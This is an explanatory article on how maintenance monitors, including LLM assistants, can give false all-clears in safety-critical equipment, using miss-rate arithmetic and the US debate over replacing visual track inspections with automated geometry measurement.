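# When an AI advises that no action is needed in safety-critical maintenance

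## What it means for a system to advise that nothing needs doing

Maintenance crews for railways, airlines, ships and process plants have long worked to a schedule. They inspect, service or replace a part after a set number of days, miles or running hours, whatever its condition. Condition monitoring adds sensors that take measurements such as vibration, temperature and pressure while the machine runs. Predictive maintenance uses those measurements to estimate when a part will fail, so that the crew can do the work when it is needed.

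Nearly all equipment is sound on any given day, so these systems usually report that a machine can keep running, that an inspection can wait, or that nothing is wrong. An *all-clear* is any such advice that the equipment needs no maintenance action now, whether the system states it or simply gives no warning. A *false reassurance* is an all-clear for equipment that did need action, and it can kill people when the part is a wheel bearing or a rotor gearbox. The opposite mistake is a *false alarm*, a warning about equipment that needed no action. False alarms come to light quickly because someone inspects the machine and finds nothing wrong, whereas nobody goes to check after an all-clear. False alarms also wear down trust, the subject of Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*.

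### Four kinds of monitoring system

The simplest kind is the fixed-threshold alarm, which does not learn from data. An engineer chooses a quantity and a limit, and the alarm sounds when a reading passes the limit. Some rules also require the reading to stay past the limit for some time. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses rules for equipment in buildings, taken from practising engineers. In these rules, a condition such as a temperature above 80°F may have to hold for two hours before the rule fires, and the system outputs nothing until then.

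An anomaly detector replaces the fixed limit with a model of normal running, learned from past data, that predicts what the sensors should read next. The scaled gap between prediction and measurement is the anomaly score. The system warns if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives the part an all-clear. The score measures how far the readings are from the pattern in the training data, which is not quite the same as the part's health, because a fault that was already there when engineers collected the data counts as normal.

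Models of remaining useful life estimate the running time, or number of cycles, before a part fails. Sharma (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines*, built one for simulated jet engines. It uses the last 30 cycles of readings from 12 sensors and the flight conditions to produce an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. Sensors show little early in an engine's life, so Sharma capped the training target at 125 cycles. An estimate near 125 therefore means only that failure is a long way off. For engines with 30 or fewer cycles left, the typical error (root mean square) was about 5 to 7 cycles.

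The estimate becomes maintenance advice when someone compares it with the maintenance schedule. If the next shop visit is 20 cycles away and the engine is estimated to last 25, the advice is to wait. If that estimate is 6 cycles too long, the engine will fail one cycle before the visit. Root mean square error treats an estimate that is 6 cycles too long the same as one that is 6 cycles too short, though only the overestimate gives false reassurance.

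Language-model maintenance assistants are the newest kind. They produce text that gives a likely cause and a recommended action, often drawing on manuals, past work orders and sensor records. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) describes the typical use, in which a sensor shows an abnormal temperature and the assistant links it to possible faults, the equipment involved and the maintenance that might follow.

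How well they do this is partly known. De Silva and colleagues turned 118 rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about alarms that have fired. About three quarters require choosing the action that fits the alarm, and the rest require choosing the one that does not. The best of 29 models scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners in a smaller trial averaged 45.0%. But when the researchers inverted the condition in a question so that the original answer no longer fitted, the leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. Although these errors were wrong maintenance actions rather than false all-clears, a model that recognises the form of a rule without evaluating the reading in it can wrongly advise either action or inaction. The result dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

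Running a language model on every reading would be slow and expensive, so designers often use a cheaper detector to decide when to call it. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) tested this arrangement on simulated jet engines. A small neural network processed every reading and called a language model only when a measure of risk crossed a threshold. In the runs that measured the quality of the diagnoses, it did so on fewer than 0.5% of time steps.

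Of the 1,600 diagnoses returned, 99 rated the severity low or medium although the anomaly score was high. Wang calls 20 cases safety-critical because they could hide a part that is wearing out, but the stated criterion for the 20 appears to be the same as for the 99. Wang used only two models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B, so the proportions are weak evidence about today's best systems. The arrangement matters here because it allows false reassurance at two points. The detector may miss a real fault, or it may raise a warning that the language model then rates as minor.

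### Four wordings, one omission

Suppose a pump has a cracked bearing, and a mechanic could open the housing on Tuesday. One system might show a green light and the word "healthy". Another might recommend deferring the inspection to the next planned stop. An assistant might write "continue operation". A threshold alarm might not go off, because no reading has passed its limit. In each case the mechanic works on something else that day, and the crack keeps growing.

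The choice of wording doesn't change the bearing's condition, but it does affect what a careful reader can learn. "Defer" should come with a date, and "continue" may come with a condition, such as a lower speed. Silence includes neither, and a monitor that has lost its connection can be as silent as one attached to a healthy pump.

Silence is also the most common form of all-clear. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the process industry. The sensors produce far too many recordings for people to examine each one, so analysts set rules for each monitored component, typically thresholds on features that software computes from the signal. An alarm sends an analyst to the recording. When no rule is triggered, nothing prompts anyone to look, and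 the silence alone amounts to a decision that nothing needs doing, though nobody in the plant would remember making it.

Psychologists call it an omission error when a person fails to act because an automated aid gave no prompt. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, reports that imperfect decision aids lead both novices and experts to make this error.

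### Counting the outcomes

To judge a monitor, engineers sort its outputs by two facts: whether it warned, and whether the part needed action. "Needed action" requires a time limit, because every part fails eventually. A sensible limit is the next check, so that a part needed action if it would otherwise have failed before then. Four outcomes follow:

- a *hit* is a warning about a part that needed action;
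- a *miss*, or false negative, is an all-clear for a part that needed action, in other words a false reassurance;
- a *false alarm* is a warning about a sound part;
- a *correct all-clear* is an all-clear for a sound part.

Two rates describe the misses, and they are easy to confuse. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty parts that receive an all-clear. The *false omission rate* is the share of all-clears that are wrong. Both have the number of misses as the numerator, but their denominators are very different.

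Suppose an operator has 10,000 parts, of which 20 will fail before the next check. The monitor catches 90% of the failing parts and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

| | Part will fail before the next check | Part is sound | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 18 hits | about 200 false alarms | about 218 |
| All-clear | 2 misses | about 9,780 correct all-clears | about 9,782 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

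The monitor gives an all-clear to 2 of the 20 failing parts, a miss rate of 10%. Of its 9,782 all-clears, those 2 are wrong, a false omission rate of about 0.02%. Both rates are accurate, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the false omission rate even if an accident investigator cited the miss rate for the same monitor.

*Accuracy*, the share of all outputs that are correct, is the figure most people ask for, but it is the least useful one here. This monitor gets 18 hits and about 9,780 correct all-clears, for an accuracy of 98.0%. A box with no sensors that always outputs "fine" would be right about all 9,980 sound parts and wrong about the 20 that fail, for an accuracy of 99.8%. The box scores higher even though it would prevent no failures and the monitor would have prevented 18.

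The monitor is more accurate than the box only if its hits outnumber its false alarms. Let *p* be the share of parts that will fail, *m* the miss rate and *f* the share of sound parts that the monitor flags. The monitor's accuracy is 1 − *pm* − (1 − *p*)*f* and the box's is 1 − *p*, so the monitor's is higher only if *p*(1 − *m*), the share of all parts that are hits, is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*, the share that are false alarms. With 18 hits, the monitor could raise no more than 17 false alarms among 9,980 sound parts and still be more accurate. Accuracy gives a missed failure and an unnecessary inspection the same weight, and when failures are rare, unnecessary inspections make up most of the errors.

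The same thing happens on a published benchmark. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (Dhande, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic dataset of machine tools in which 66 of the 2,000 machines in the test set fail. A model that always predicts "no failure" is 96.7% accurate but catches none of the 66. Dhande and colleagues instead chose their warning thresholds by cost, treating a missed failure as fifty times as expensive as a false alarm. Even that ratio covers only downtime and repairs, not loss of life.

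Accuracy can also rise when a change makes a system more dangerous. Cutting false alarms is the first of four aims that Löwenmark and colleagues drew from interviews with industrial analysts. The aim is reasonable, since fewer than 20% of alarms in current systems count as informative. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 parts adds an assistant to review the 218 warnings, and it correctly dismisses 180 of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses one of the hits. The crew now faces 37 warnings, nearly half of them right, and accuracy rises from 98.0% to 99.8%. Every figure the crew sees from day to day has improved, but misses have gone from 2 to 3, raising the miss rate from 10% to 15%.

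The false omission rate also has a weakness, because it depends on how common faults are. In the original example, a part has a 1 in 500 chance of failing before the next check, and an all-clear cuts that to about 1 in 4,900. If the same monitor is used on an older fleet in which 200 parts in 10,000 will fail, it still misses 10% of them, which is now 20 parts, and about 1 in 480 of its all-clears is wrong. An all-clear is then about ten times as likely to be wrong, even though the monitor hasn't changed. Someone choosing between monitors therefore needs the miss rate, but to judge a particular all-clear they need the false omission rate for that fleet at that age.

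### How long an all-clear lasts

All these counts are based on the assumption that the part will be checked again. The date of that check matters as much as the quality of the monitor, because an all-clear applies to the part's condition at one moment and the part keeps wearing afterwards.

Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a report for the US Department of Defense, set out reliability-centred maintenance, a method that deals with this directly. The department's current manual, also titled *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024), marks two points in a part's decline. Potential failure (P) is the point at which there is evidence of an impending failure, such as a visible crack or a change in vibration. Functional failure (F) is the point at which the part no longer does its job to the standard the user needs. The interval between them is the *P-F interval*, which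 engineers can measure in days, miles, running hours or cycles.

The manual's main rule is that the time between inspections must be shorter than the P-F interval. In its example, a brake pad reaches potential failure when it has worn down to 1/16 of an inch, and functional failure when braking is diminished. The P-F interval between those two points is 40,000 miles, so an inspection every 10,000 miles will find the wear in time.

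An all-clear holds only for a limited time. Suppose a crack in an axle becomes detectable 60 days before the axle breaks. A perfect inspection that finds no crack guarantees only 60 days, because a crack could become detectable the next day. If inspections are 30 days apart, inspectors have two chances to find any crack before the axle breaks. If they are 90 days apart, a crack that becomes detectable on day 1 breaks the axle on day 61, about a month before the next inspection. The inspector who gave the all-clear on day 0 made no mistake, but it was still false reassurance because it didn't hold until the next inspection.

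The usable time is shorter still, because the crew needs time to act on the warning. If a new axle takes 20 days to arrive and the old one stays in service meanwhile, a crack that leads to failure in 60 days is found too late on day 50. The manual therefore also requires a P-F interval long enough to act in. The interval must be reasonably consistent too, because the crew can't set a safe date for the next inspection if a fault sometimes takes 60 days to cause failure and sometimes 6.

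Real inspections also miss things. A common rule of thumb sets the gap between checks at half the P-F interval, which gives two chances to find the fault. If each check finds it 90% of the time, both will miss it in one case out of a hundred. That may do for a fan in an office building. For dangerous faults, the US Naval Air Systems Command works backwards from the risk it will accept. If each check detects the fault with probability *d*, then *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *d*) to the power *n*. Setting that equal to an acceptable risk *A* gives the number of checks that must fit inside the P-F interval:

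*n* = ln *A* / ln(1 − *d*)

In Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, Gary West works through a case in which twelve bolts, hidden from the operator, hold together a structure that may collapse if any four come apart. The P-F interval is 730 days, starting when the first bolt begins to loosen. A visual check finds a loosening bolt 90% of the time, and the owner will accept a risk of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five checks in that interval, so someone must look every 146 days, whereas the rule of thumb would have allowed 365 days between checks.

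The formula assumes that each check has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. That is plausible when different inspectors come on different days, but much less so for a sensor in a fixed position whose readings go through the same software every time. If the 10% of faults that a check misses are ones the sensor cannot register at all, perhaps because the crack is on the far side of the part, more readings will not find them. A monitor that takes a reading every second leaves almost no gap between checks, but its miss rate may not shrink.

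The point P depends as much on the detection method as on the part. An inspector with ultrasonic equipment might find a bearing defect weeks before a temperature sensor registers it. If an operator drops the ultrasonic inspection and keeps only the sensor, P moves closer to F, and each all-clear covers less time. The Department of Defense's manual also allows a part's predicted remaining useful life to set how often a crew checks it. An estimate that is too long then both indicates that the part can keep running and delays the inspection that would have exposed the error.

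Some engineers and operators think a clean result from a good monitor can replace the scheduled check, because the monitor takes readings far more often than any inspector could. Others would keep every scheduled check and use the monitor as an addition, because dropping a check removes a chance to find faults the monitor missed. A third group would let an operator drop or delay a particular check once there is evidence that the monitor finds the same fault early enough and often enough, but only for as long as that evidence holds.

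## The case for letting a clean result replace scheduled checks

Engineers who think a clean result can replace a scheduled check argue first that checking is itself risky. Scheduled checks send workers onto railway lines and into machinery, mostly to look at sound equipment, and the workers sometimes get hurt or break something. If a monitor finds the same faults sooner, they argue, the schedule adds risk without adding safety. US freight railroads have made this case in the most detail, using figures from trials on working track.

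### Harm from maintenance itself

In their 1978 report, Nowlan and Heap sorted airliner components by how the chance of failure changed with age. Only 11% showed a pattern for which a fixed age limit might help. The largest group, 68%, was most likely to fail soon after installation, after which the risk fell to a fairly steady level.

Routine replacement can make failure more likely for parts that fail most often when new. Suppose a seal has a 1% chance of failing in its first month and a 0.1% chance in each later month. If a crew leaves a seal that is past its first month in place for a year, the chance of failure is about 1.2%. If the crew replaces it at the start of the year, the chance rises to about 2.1%, because the new seal has to get through its first month.

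Some early failures come from faulty new parts rather than the mechanic's work, so the 68% doesn't measure the damage that maintenance does. But maintenance does sometimes cause damage. Norfolk Southern (2025), a large US freight railroad, lists the few broken rails on its test track that the signal system did not detect. A track-surfacing crew accidentally caused one of these breaks and then found it.

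The 1978 figures are a better argument against replacing parts at a fixed age than against inspecting them. Nowlan and Heap wanted crews to look for signs of failure and leave sound parts alone. The argument against scheduled checks is strongest for those that involve taking something apart, because a mechanic who opens a gearbox may let in dirt or refit a seal badly, while looking at a rail does not disturb it.

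Railroads argue more from the danger to inspectors, who walk the track or drive along it in hi-rail vehicles, which are road vehicles with retractable rail wheels. Slips and falls are the largest source of employee injury, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), and hi-rail vehicles are at particular risk near level crossings. Neither the association nor Norfolk Southern estimates how many injuries fewer inspections would prevent. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US safety regulator, will count inspector safety as a benefit only if a railroad can link fewer visual inspections to fewer injuries.

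### What the railroads asked for

US rules that have changed little since 1971 require inspectors to examine busier main lines by eye twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, asked the regulator for a waiver. *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025), written for the association, proposed combining automated measurement with visual inspection. *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* (Stephens, 2025) gives the terms as at least two visual inspections a month and at least one automated inspection. The regulator later agreed to a smaller cut, to one visual inspection a week.

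The automated equipment uses lasers and motion sensors on a locomotive or boxcar to measure track geometry as the train runs. Track geometry includes the distance between the rails, their relative height, and any bends or dips. An onboard computer lists the places where the track is outside the limits, staff verify the list, and crews make repairs. This is a fixed-threshold alarm, so leaving a stretch of track off the list implies that it is within the limits.

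Automatic track geometry systems can measure more precisely than an inspector. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021) gives a tolerance of 0.04 inches for the distance between the rails. An inspector on foot with good hand tools might get within 1/16 of an inch (about 0.06), but 1/8 (about 0.13) is more likely. The machine's advantage is smaller for twist in the track, where its tolerance is 0.10 inches. An inspector in a moving hi-rail vehicle can easily see large deviations but has to get out to measure small ones. The machine also measures the track under the weight of a train, which a visual inspection can't reproduce.

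Supporters add that automated inspections happen more often. They can, because a railroad can attach the equipment to ordinary trains, but the petition did not require the greater frequency. It would have replaced two visual inspections a week, or about nine a month, with a minimum of three inspections a month, two visual and one automated. At that minimum, the case depends on one automated inspection being worth about seven visual ones.

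### Results of the trials

Starting in 2018, six of the largest freight railroads ran trials in which the regulator let them reduce visual inspections in stages while automated equipment measured the track. Norfolk Southern's figures are the clearest and cover about 1,042 miles of track between Virginia and Ohio. "Special trackwork" in the table means switches and the diamonds where tracks cross.

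| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Required visual inspections | twice a week | once a week | twice a month |
| Geometry defects per 100 miles | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Share of defects found in special trackwork | 75% | 81% | 89% |
| Hours of track occupancy | 1,841 | 1,727 | 1,531 |

Norfolk Southern concludes that track quality and safety improved as visual inspections became less frequent. However, the automated equipment ran at least three times a month in every phase, so by Phase III crews had been repairing the defects it found for much longer. The track might have improved just as much if inspectors had kept to the old schedule. A similar stretch of line with automated runs and twice-weekly inspections throughout would have shown whether this was true, but the railroad describes no such comparison. The trial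 also had three times as many automated runs as the petition would have required.

These rates are based on few defects. At three runs a month, the equipment covered about 9,400 miles in each of the first two phases and 37,500 in the third. If the rates refer to miles measured, they amount to roughly 10, 4 and 8 defects. The drop from 10 to 4 could easily be chance, but the improvement over the whole trial probably isn't, because the last phase covered four times the mileage of the first and had fewer defects.

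The regulator's inspectors supply better evidence. They collected data separately during the trial and also found fewer visual defects as it went on. Norfolk Southern's inspectors might have reported fewer defects because they were looking less often, but that can't explain a fall in the regulator's count. The regulator's data still don't separate the effect of fewer visual inspections from the effect of months of automated measurement and repair.

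The other trials add less evidence than one would expect from their number. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) records that CSX, another of the six, did not try to go below two visual inspections a week, and the regulator later said that several railroads never went below the required frequency. Stephens quotes the petition's combined figures for all the trials and waivers, a defect ratio of 3.08 beforehand and 0.24 over the life of the programmes. Where inspectors kept to the full schedule, an improvement is evidence for adding automated measurement, which any railroad can do without permission, rather than for reducing inspections.

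By November 2021, no derailment caused by track geometry had occurred on any of the test territories. That is reassuring, but few were likely anyway, since the whole country had 382 reportable derailments from all track causes in 2020.

There is good evidence that more measurement leads to better track geometry. McBeth (2021) gave North Dakota legislators figures for BNSF, the railroad that ran the first trial. As automated testing in the state grew from 9,380 miles to 14,057 and then 23,212, defects per 100 miles fell from 12.33 to 5.33 and then 2.32. Multiplying the rates by the mileage shows that total defects fell from about 1,160 to 540, even though the equipment covered two and a half times the distance.

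### Where 4.54 and 0.01 come from

News stories often quote a much more dramatic comparison. *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story in The Hill, gives a rate of 0.01 defects per 100 miles for manual inspections over two years of testing, and 4.54 on the section where BNSF combined automated equipment with fewer inspections.

The same two figures appear in a 2023 court opinion from BNSF's suit against the regulator for refusing to extend its waiver. Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company versus Federal Railroad Administration*, cites BNSF's own observation that manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles and automated inspection detected 4.54. Smith does not say which track or period the figures cover, or whether a mile inspected twice counts twice. Both figures probably count only geometry defects, since those are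 what the equipment measures.

The opinion also includes the regulator's finding that automated inspection identified 200 defects for every one that inspectors found by eye. This doesn't match the figures of 4.54 and 0.01, which give a ratio of 454. Even if 0.01 was rounded down from 0.015, the ratio would be about 300, so the two comparisons must cover different track, periods or types of defect.

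A rate per mile inspected would also be lower for whoever inspects the same track more often. If an inspector reports a defect on Monday, inspecting that mile again on Thursday adds a mile to the total but no new defect. With nine visual inspections a month against three automated runs, this could account for a factor of about three, far less than the factor of 200. The direction of the result is undisputed. The inspectors' union agreed that the automated cars found more defects, according to Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection*. Crawford (2022) quotes Norfolk Southern as reporting that its equipment, rather than its inspectors, found almost all the geometry defects in its trial.

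A rate of 4.54 is ordinary for this kind of equipment. Geometry cars run by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) recorded 8,452 exceptions in 188,146 miles in the first eleven months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles. Norfolk Southern's trial began at 0.11, although the railroad gives an industry average of 5.91. Either its test track was in exceptionally good condition or it counted defects differently. If the track was that good, the same equipment would have a higher false omission rate on a worse line.

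Supporters also cite a high rate of defects per 100 miles in BNSF's comparison as evidence that the machine detects more, and a low rate in the trials as evidence that the track has improved. But the rate would also fall if the machine were losing sensitivity. The regulator guards against this for track geometry by comparing the railroads' findings with those of its own cars. An operator without a second instrument could wrongly conclude that its fleet was improving when its monitor was failing.

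### Sending inspectors where the risk is higher

The railroads want inspectors to spend less time on plain track, which the machine measures well, and more on switches, crossings and places where the machine has found early signs of trouble. Norfolk Southern points to the share of defects found in special trackwork, which rose from 75% to 89%, as a sign that this shift worked.

That share can rise even if inspectors find no more defects in switches. Suppose they find 75 defects in special trackwork and 25 elsewhere, then later find 75 again but only 9 elsewhere. The share rises from 75% to 89%. They may have found 16 fewer defects because the track improved or because nobody looked. Norfolk Southern gives only percentages, so we can't tell which from its figures, though the regulator's count suggests the track improved.

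Redeployment also weakens the argument about injuries. Required visual inspections fell by more than three quarters between Phase I and Phase III, but track occupancy fell by only 17%, because inspectors spent much of the time they saved doing other work on the track. That may be a good use of their time, but it leaves them exposed to many of the same hazards.

The railroads also have a commercial reason to want the change. Norfolk Southern estimates from modelling that each patrol takes up between 1.3 and 3 train slots on a single-track line. Cutting patrols from eight a month to two would make room for roughly 8 to 18 more trains a month.

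Aircraft makers want to tailor inspections to each aircraft. Airlines now follow the same structural maintenance programme for every aircraft of the same configuration, with margins wide enough to cover differences in how individual aircraft fly. In *Route to Condition Based Maintenance in the Commercial Aviation Industry*, Daverschot, van Doeselaar and colleagues at Airbus set an "ultimate target" of inspecting an airframe only when its own usage or detected damage calls for it.

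*Enabling the Journey Towards Condition Based Maintenance for Airframe* (Baris, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2023) describes how this would work. The aircraft records accelerations, altitude and other conditions on each flight. Engineering models convert the recordings into loads on the structure and compare the resulting fatigue with what the designers assumed. An aircraft with less fatigue than assumed could go longer between inspections. The calculations are slow for a large fleet, so Airbus is developing machine-learning models that approximate them.

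If an airline flies an aircraft harder than the designers assumed, cracks may grow faster than a fixed schedule allows for. Under this plan, a record of the actual loads could reveal the problem and lead to an earlier inspection. But both Airbus papers describe plans, and neither reports what happened when an airline dropped an inspection. A fatigue calculation is also based on flight loads, not an examination of the metal, so it may miss a dent made by a baggage truck at the gate. This is one reason Airbus intends to add sensors that detect damage.

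### Whether the monitor can see the faults that matter

All these arguments assume that the monitor can detect the faults the old check was meant to find. On the railways, it can't detect all of them directly. The regulator told Congress in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect covered by its track safety rules. Smith (2024), in a second opinion in the BNSF case, quotes the regulator's list of what automated inspection cannot directly detect: poor drainage, vegetation, the condition of the ties under the rails, defects in the bars that join rails, and components such as switches and crossings.

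The railroads' main answer is that hidden faults affect the geometry. If a tie rots or the ground beneath it softens, the rails will eventually shift under a train, and the machine will measure it. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told the Associated Press that the system looks at "the ultimate performance" of the track. This argument is reasonable for faults that develop slowly and move the rails early. It is weaker for faults that move the rails only just before failure, because the P-F interval is then short. An inspector might notice a blocked drain long before the track above it sinks.

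Norfolk Southern's other answer is that different methods already find the remaining faults. It uses X-ray equipment to find decay inside ties, and it does special inspections after storms and floods. During the 18-month trial, required visual inspections found none of its broken rails. The signal system found most of them, and other equipment and crews found the rest. There were only a few breaks, but this is the best direct evidence that a scheduled check can add little for a particular fault. The result depends on the signal system, so the argument would not carry over to a line without one.

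Cameras may eventually cover more of the list. BNSF's Track Health Optical Recognition system photographs the track with high-speed cameras. According to Murphy (2026), BNSF says the system photographed 165,000 miles of track in 2025 and found 1,900 defects. We can't calculate a miss rate from that figure without a count of the defects the system missed. Many camera systems use machine learning to recognise components and faults, and in 2023 the regulator considered them not yet proven to be as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections.

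Inspectors, then, still have to find some faults by eye. The Association of American Railroads itself accepts that people are best at judging vegetation, turnouts and frogs, the castings where one rail crosses another. Under its petition, inspectors would have looked for these about every 15 days instead of every three or four. Suppose a fault that only an inspector can see takes 10 days to cause a failure, and inspections never miss it. Inspectors on the old schedule would always have caught it in time. With 15 days between inspections, it would cause a failure before the next inspection in a third of cases.

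As a safeguard, the petition would have required a railroad to return to the normal schedule if automated runs found more than 4 geometry defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.2 of the most serious kind, for two months in a row. But both limits covered only defects that the equipment can measure. If other kinds of faults were increasing, the railroad could stay within the limits and keep inspecting less often.

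## The case for keeping every scheduled check

The opposing view is that a monitor may add work to the schedule but never cancel any. A warning sends a crew out early, but after an all-clear the inspector still comes on the scheduled day. The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), the US track workers' union, takes this position and wants railroads to run their geometry machines more often than the rules require while keeping every visual inspection. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of transport unions, agrees in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025).

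Both sides therefore want the machines. BMWED president Tony Cardwell told a House subcommittee that no rule stops railroads from running them as often as they like, and that the railroads had opposed a 2024 proposal to require a few runs a year (*Written Testimony of Tony Cardwell*, 2025). The union represents the inspectors and has their jobs to protect, while the railroads stand to gain train slots.

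### Objections in Congress

Twelve senators wrote to the regulator asking it to reject the railroads' petition (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2025). They wrote that the railroads had not explained how checking less often for faults the machines cannot detect would reduce derailments. Rick Larsen and Dina Titus, senior Democrats on the House transportation committee, made the same request in their own letter (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats, 2025).

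Both letters also objected to the petition's proposal to let railroads wait up to 72 hours to act on a defect found by a machine. When an inspector finds a defect, the railroad must repair it or protect trains from it at once. During the wait, trains could have run as if the machine had given an all-clear. The Association of American Railroads replied that a broken rail would still need immediate action, and that the rules for high-speed passenger track already allow two days for lesser defects. The Federal Railroad Administration settled on 24 hours, but required immediate protection for the most serious defects. The 24 hours begin only when a trained employee has validated the data, which must happen promptly but has no fixed time limit.

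In March 2026 a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the Secure Tracks Act, which would write twice-weekly visual inspection into law (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill*). Two months later, *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) proposed adding similar terms to a large transport bill. The amendment would require two visual inspections a week on faster main lines and up to four machine runs a year on most track. It would also forbid the government from waiving a safety rule if the substitute method fails to detect "all defect conditions" that the regulations recognise. If that test is taken literally, no single method could pass it, including visual inspection, because an inspector cannot see a crack inside a rail.

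The House committee adopted the amendment by 35 votes to 31 (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). The full House had not voted on the bill by 6 November 2026, and Davis thought a vote unlikely before the new Congress (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). Meanwhile, the regulator's waiver lets railroads inspect by eye once a week.

### What the machine measures

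The unions' main argument is about coverage. A track geometry system can warn only about the quantities it measures. The Federal Railroad Administration uses five of them to judge whether a railroad may keep its waiver:

- *gage* is the distance between the rails;
- *profile* is how even each rail is, up and down, along its length;
- *alignment* is how far each rail strays sideways from its intended line;
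- *crosslevel* is the difference in height between the two rails at one point;
- *warp*, or twist, is how much the crosslevel changes over a short distance.

It also counts curves whose shape is wrong for the speed limit. None of these readings reveals a missing spike, a tree across the track, or a rotten tie that still holds the rail in place. The monthly machine runs also don't have to cover crossovers or the diverging routes at switches. If the machine runs straight through a switch, a clean result doesn't clear the whole switch, because the machine didn't measure the diverging route.

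### The 26% figure

BMWED says automated inspection can detect only 26% of track-related defects and that only a person can detect the other 74%. The 26% comes from counting types of defect, because six of the 23 types that inspectors must look for concern geometry. TTD therefore refers to 26% of the "types of defects". The figure doesn't measure the share of defects that occur, because it gives a type with one case a year the same weight as a type with thousands.

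The machine's share is smaller if we count defects instead. Before cutting inspections, railroads had to give the regulator their inspection records for the previous month. BMWED added up what two of them submitted:

| | Inspectors, all defects | Inspectors, geometry defects | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

If no defect appears in both lists, geometry accounts for 875 of BNSF's 7,861 defects, or 11%, and for 7.5% of Union Pacific's. Any overlap would make the shares smaller. By this measure, the union's 26% overstates the machines' share. But counting defects gives a loose bolt the same weight as a rail about to give way, when what matters is each kind of defect's share of the derailment risk. Cardwell told Congress that the machines don't inspect for the defects behind most track-caused derailments, but gave no figure.

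The railroads reply that most other faults eventually shift the rails, and the machine can measure that shift. Cardwell argues that the machine finds only defects, while inspectors find problems before they become defects. Both could be right about the same rotten tie, since an inspector could see the rot before the rails move and the machine could detect the movement later.

### The arithmetic of a second check

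A second check is useful even for faults that both methods can find. Suppose a line has 1,000 faults and the machine misses 10% of them, or 100. If an inspector also misses 10%, independently of the machine, the inspector finds 90 of those 100. Together they miss 10 faults, or 1%.

Suppose the railroad cancels the inspection wherever the machine finds no fault. Nobody looks at the 100 faults the machine missed, so the miss rate returns to 10%. The inspector still visits the 900 places where the machine warned of a fault. If the inspector can overrule those warnings and wrongly dismisses 10% of them, the railroad misses another 90 faults. The miss rate is then 19%, nearly twice that of either check alone. The Federal Railroad Administration limits this danger by counting every machine finding as a defect unless a qualified reviewer decides that the reading was wrong.

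The waiver is much milder than cancelling the inspection, because an inspector still comes every week. A fault the machine missed is usually still found, but later. If faults appear at random times and inspections are evenly spaced, the average wait rises from about 1.75 days to 3.5. The extra wait is most dangerous for faults that can cause a derailment within a week.

Defect counts are a poor guide to this danger because a defect found on day six counts the same as one found on day two, even though more trains have run over it. BMWED reports that Union Pacific's inspectors found about 610 defects in the first month of the waiver, compared with 645 in the earlier records. That is roughly what we would expect if inspectors were finding the same faults a few days later.

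The 1% figure holds only if the two checks miss faults independently. If the inspector misses half of the faults that the machine missed, the two together miss 5%. If the inspector misses all of them, the second check adds nothing. Both checks can miss a fault for the same reason. For example, a crack too small to see may also be too small to shift the rail. Inspectors are also more likely to miss what the machine missed if they look less carefully after a clean machine result.

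Two checks with different blind spots can together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose half of all faults concern geometry. The machine misses 10% of those and all of the others, while the inspector misses 80% of the geometry faults and 10% of the others. Overall, the machine misses 55% and the inspector 45%. Together they miss only 9%, because each finds most of what the other misses. If their misses were independent, they would together miss about 25%.

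In this example, the inspector cuts the miss rate from 100% to 10% for non-geometry faults, but only from 10% to 8% for geometry faults. The case for a visual check is much weaker for geometry faults, but a railroad can't easily drop the check for those alone, because an inspector looks for both kinds on the same trip.

### Faults that nobody listed

A threshold alarm can't respond to a fault no one thought to measure, but a person might notice it. Roy Morrison, BMWED's safety director, said in an Associated Press story in The Hill that an inspector will often "spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet", then get out and measure. The union also says inspectors notice several small defects that could together derail a train, even if the machine registers no problem. Morrison and Cardwell argue that this ability depends on frequent visits, because inspectors who know the track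 well can see when it has changed.

This is plausible, but the evidence is anecdotal. Railroads classify each defect in the reports they file under the waiver by the regulation it breaks, so the reports are unlikely to show how often an inspector found something no one had anticipated.

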